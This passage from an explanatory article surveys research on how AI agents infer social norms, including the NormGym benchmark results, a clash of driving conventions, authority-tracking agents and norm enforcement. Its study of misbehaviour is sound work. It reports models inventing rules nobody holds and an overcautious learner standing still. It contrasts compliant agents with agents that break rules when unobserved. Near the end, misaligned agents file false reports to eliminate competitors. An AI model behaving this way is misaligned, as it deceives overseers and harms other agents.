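- 12 access norms limit where agents may go, such as leaving only by the left door;
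- 11 procedure norms limit how or when they move, such as only on even-numbered turns;
- 16 coordination norms set the shape of the queue at a counter;
- 11 allocation norms govern shared space, such as allowing at most two agents in a marked zone.

An agent can break any of these norms, but a red cross that everyone can see then marks it for one time step. The agent also loses 20 points, twice the reward for reaching a goal. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see violations as well as compliance.

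The language model spends 200 steps as a newcomer in a simulated café. At each step, it receives a picture and a description of the scene, chooses a move, and writes down what it thinks the norm is. Its last stated belief stays fixed during the tests, in which it plays three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout, such as a bank or a library. In each episode, it has to reach a target and leave within 100 steps. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so the model can't comply by luck. Joint success means reaching both goals without violating the norm.

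| | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

Four smaller open models managed between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

The last row shows that the main difficulty is inferring the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56% of the café tests when it had to infer the norm and about 9% when it knew the norm, so not knowing it accounted for roughly five-sixths of the failures. The small drop in new layouts suggests that the models learned rules and not just safe routes through the café.

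The ranking of the models is less certain. Each model learned each norm only once, and the three café tests of that norm all used the same belief. The results rest on 50 attempts at learning, not 150, so some of Claude Opus 5's 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be chance. The lead also varied by norm family. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of queue tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation norms.

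People's 88.0% score counts only the best participant on each norm. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each one. If every participant had a 41% chance of success, the best of four would still succeed on 88% of the norms. The result shows that people can learn most of these norms, but not that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

### Learning mainly from their own mistakes

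To find out what the models learned from, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score every stated belief against the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these scores, but they saw each score and the reasons for it first, which may have swayed them. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stalled, even though the models kept breaking the norms and being penalized.

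A model's beliefs improved most after it violated a norm itself, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group (the agents wear shirts in three colours). Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, but the model kept its belief until it was penalised for one of its own moves.

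In this environment every violation brings a penalty, so one unpunished move was enough to refute the model's belief. Even assuming that only one violation in 20 is punished, 173 unpunished moves, treated as independent evidence, should have cut the odds that the belief was true by a factor of about 7,000.

The design of the test may explain some of the general pattern. According to the appendix, the model's instructions describe its own penalties in words, whereas other agents' penalties appear as crosses in the picture. Its memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps with a penalty, so by step 96 it no longer included most of the 173 moves. Compliant moves are also far more common than violations, and even an ideal learner would change its belief only slightly after each compliant move.

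These features make the kinds of evidence harder to compare, but they don't explain away the example, because the model could have dropped its belief after any one of those moves. People in the same test said they had relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on others and on their own mistakes. The Bayesian learner in the simulated orchard also learned most of its community's norms just by watching.

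An agent that must break a norm to learn it can manage in a café, where the penalty is a red cross, but at a road junction its first mistake could cause a collision.

### Rules that nobody holds

The models also inferred norms that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in its final belief. Of all the rules it listed, 43% had no basis in the true norm and another 29% only repeated its instructions. In one case, it correctly inferred that the queue bent to the left but added an exit route and several areas to avoid.

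Such extra rules may barely lower the score. A newcomer who avoids a patch of floor that nobody cares about will still succeed if there is another way round, so obeying several candidate norms at once can be a safe response. But the newcomer will also expect others to avoid that patch, and will be wrong about where they will walk. Others may also fail to predict what the newcomer does, as when a car stops for a rule nobody else holds and surprises the driver behind it.

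*NormGym* tests whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely copying its neighbours. The researchers took eight norms that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, so it was not simply imitating. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door, and in one of these it mistook the pauses for evidence about queueing and right of way.

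Agents can also be too cautious. The researchers trained a separate trial-and-error learner on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler of two versions reached all its goals in the café and mostly ignored the norms. With penalties, it learned that moving was risky but not which moves were forbidden, so it stood still more than half the time and reached only about 11% of its goals. Joint success barely changed, from 6.7% to 8.0%.

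### Training on the parts of the task

To see whether practice would fix this, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried four exercises: picking the right norm from a list, choosing a permitted move, judging whether another agent's move was a violation, and a mixture of the last two.

After training, the model picked the right norm in the exercises 47% of the time, up from 17%, and judged other agents' moves correctly 80% of the time, up from 53%. Little of this improvement carried over to the café. Joint success there rose from 0.0% to 13.7% with the mixed exercise (seven of 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms) and to no more than 3.9% with any of the others.

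After training, the model's beliefs still hardly changed in response to what happened to others. It could judge a move when asked, but it did not use that ability to revise its beliefs while pursuing a goal. A larger model might gain more from the same training, but the experiment did not test this.

*NormGym* is simpler than a real workplace in ways that should make learning easier. The norm never changes, penalties are public and immediate, and the neighbours follow scripts. All the neighbours follow the same norm, except for one that ignores it. The newcomer has to infer the community's norm, but rarely has to work out which norm a particular agent is enacting.

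### Two conventions on one road

In an older experiment, described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) put two models with different driving conventions on the same simulated two-lane road, with an ambulance approaching from behind. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which in the experiment meant moving to the left. GPT-4 Vision described the scene to both models, and each then chose an action such as changing lane or keeping its speed.

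The two specialised models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while two copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training blocked it in only two. Drivers who each chose a side by tossing a coin would clash about half the time, so the specialised pair did worse than chance. As with the two readings of a traffic light, agents that firmly follow opposite conventions can coordinate worse than agents that follow none.

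Two copies of one model are likely to make the same choice for the same reasons, so the untrained pair's low failure rate does not show that they could infer each other's norms. The specialised models had learned incompatible answers, so the design made a high failure rate almost inevitable. The experiment shows how much damage an undetected mismatch can do, but it gives little evidence of how well a model could detect a mismatch if it had time to watch the other car start to move.

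Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is simple and may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. The models are also about three years old. *NormGym* used much newer ones but did not include competing conventions, and neither did the naming game in which groups of language models settled on a shared name.

In principle, the drivers could solve the problem by talking. Both want to let the ambulance through, so if one announced a side, the other would have no reason to disagree. Hammond and colleagues expect language models to make this easier in many settings, but not where agents have to decide in a split second or where communication takes too many resources. In those cases, agents need either a shared norm in advance or a good model of what the other will do.

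### Learning whose word counts

One proposed remedy is for agents to learn who decides what counts as acceptable. For example, when an officer waves cars through a red light, a driver who knows that other drivers follow the officer can predict how they will respond to every gesture, without learning a separate rule for each.

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) built this idea into an agent that ran on GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. The agent joined a farming village where people could pick five kinds of fruit. One or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should pick, and villagers criticised those who picked the wrong one. The villagers did not necessarily listen to every chieftain.

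Before acting, the agent predicted whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It gave each chieftain a weight and lowered the weight of those whose rulings didn't match the community's criticism. Suppose two chieftains start with equal weights and the agent halves a chieftain's weight after each mismatch. If one has three mismatches and the other has none, the other ends up with eight-ninths of the total weight.

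In the first experiment, the villagers ignored the only chieftain. With five villagers to learn from, the new agent almost stopped following him, while an ordinary GPT-4 agent often kept following him despite the criticism. With only one villager, the new agent also followed him much of the time. In the second experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains. The new agent picked the fruit that chieftain named at least 90% of the time in every version, while the ordinary agent often failed to.

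These results come from three repeats of each trial, with villagers whose behaviour the researchers had programmed. The villagers agreed on a single fruit, so an agent could have done well just by copying them. The advantage of tracking authority would show more clearly if the chieftain changed his mind, because an agent that knew whom to follow could switch at once. Sarkar and colleagues say they did not closely study what motivates villagers to obey or criticise. They also warn that an agent with this skill might learn to manipulate institutions for its own ends.

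### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell turned the same idea into a research agenda, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026. They define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. They argue that giving an agent laws and values in advance will not be enough, because norms change and no set of instructions covers every case.

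Their formal definition counts an agent as competent to within ε if, averaged over the communities it might enter, it does at most ε worse than an agent that already knows the norms. *NormGym* gives a rough illustration of this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.7 points lower in the café when it had to infer the norm than when it knew it. Hadfield and colleagues point out that ε can't fall below some minimum if the only way to learn a rule is to break it. An agent that ignores other people's mistakes has to learn by breaking rules even where it could have learned by watching.

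A competent agent is good at avoiding penalties, while a compliant agent also follows the rules when nobody would catch it breaking them. A driver who runs red lights only where there are no cameras is competent but not compliant. An observer who has seen him only at junctions with cameras will mistake him for a compliant driver.

The agenda names five abilities for researchers to build:

- noticing sanctions and tracing them to their cause;
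- forecasting how a community would classify an action that the agent hasn't yet taken;
- learning what sanctions have in common across communities;
- finding and consulting sources of authority;
- telling the people it works for what a breach is likely to cost, and distinguishing a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake.

One proposal would also give agents institutions to consult. Citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would maintain a written standard and a set of worked examples, and an agent could send them questions while it worked. A purchasing agent might ask whether it may drop a supplier because a local politician dislikes him. This could prevent a lot of guesswork in business decisions, which can often wait for an answer. It would help less at a road junction, where an agent has to decide immediately, or with customs that nobody has recorded.

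Hadfield is also a co-author of *NormGym* and *Normative Modules*, so the test and both remedies share the assumption that a norm is a classification of behaviour that the group backs with sanctions. This definition suits rules about queues and fruit, but it fits pure conventions less well. A driver who moves left for an ambulance while everyone else moves right learns of her mistake from the blocked road, whether or not anyone disapproves.

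Other researchers doubt that sanctions work on AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that fines and imprisonment are hard to apply to agents that do not, by default, value money or freedom, and that informal sanctions are similarly hard to apply to agents insensitive to reputation. Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested twelve language models as purchasing chatbots and report that stating the penalty for breaking a rule can lead a model to treat the rule as a calculation that favours breaking it, rather than as an obligation. But models with safety training mostly kept to the rules.

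These objections apply more to compliance than to inference. An agent that isn't deterred by a fine can still learn from it what the community forbids.

### Can a newcomer trust a sanction?

All of these proposals treat a sanction as evidence that someone has broken a norm. This is always true in *NormGym*, but in a community where agents compete, some may accuse a neighbour for other reasons.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that marketed products, ran competing chatbots or shared a fishery. The agents knew the norms and could report each other for breaking them. Under the simplest system, any report removed the agent it named. Half the agents in each group were misaligned because the researchers had either trained them on harmful material from unrelated fields, such as bad medical advice, or instructed them to win at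 all costs.

In the marketing and chatbot groups, misaligned agents with the harmful training filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. Well-behaved agents were eliminated nearly as fast as the others. In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives, since removing any competitor helps a marketer, whereas a fisher gains most by removing those who overfish.

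The agents already knew the norms, so the experiment did not test what a newcomer would conclude from the false reports. The example of the visitor to the painted square gives an idea of the effect. Her confidence in the norm rose from 74% to 98% when she heard someone told off. If people with a grudge shouted at 15% of walkers and she knew this, her confidence would rise only to about 86%. If she didn't know, it would still rise to 98%.

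Ye and Steinhardt found that enforcement became harder to exploit when the system kept a record of each agent's reliability and imposed escalating penalties for repeated false reports. A newcomer has no such record to consult at first, but it can still give more weight to complaints from accusers who have nothing to gain.
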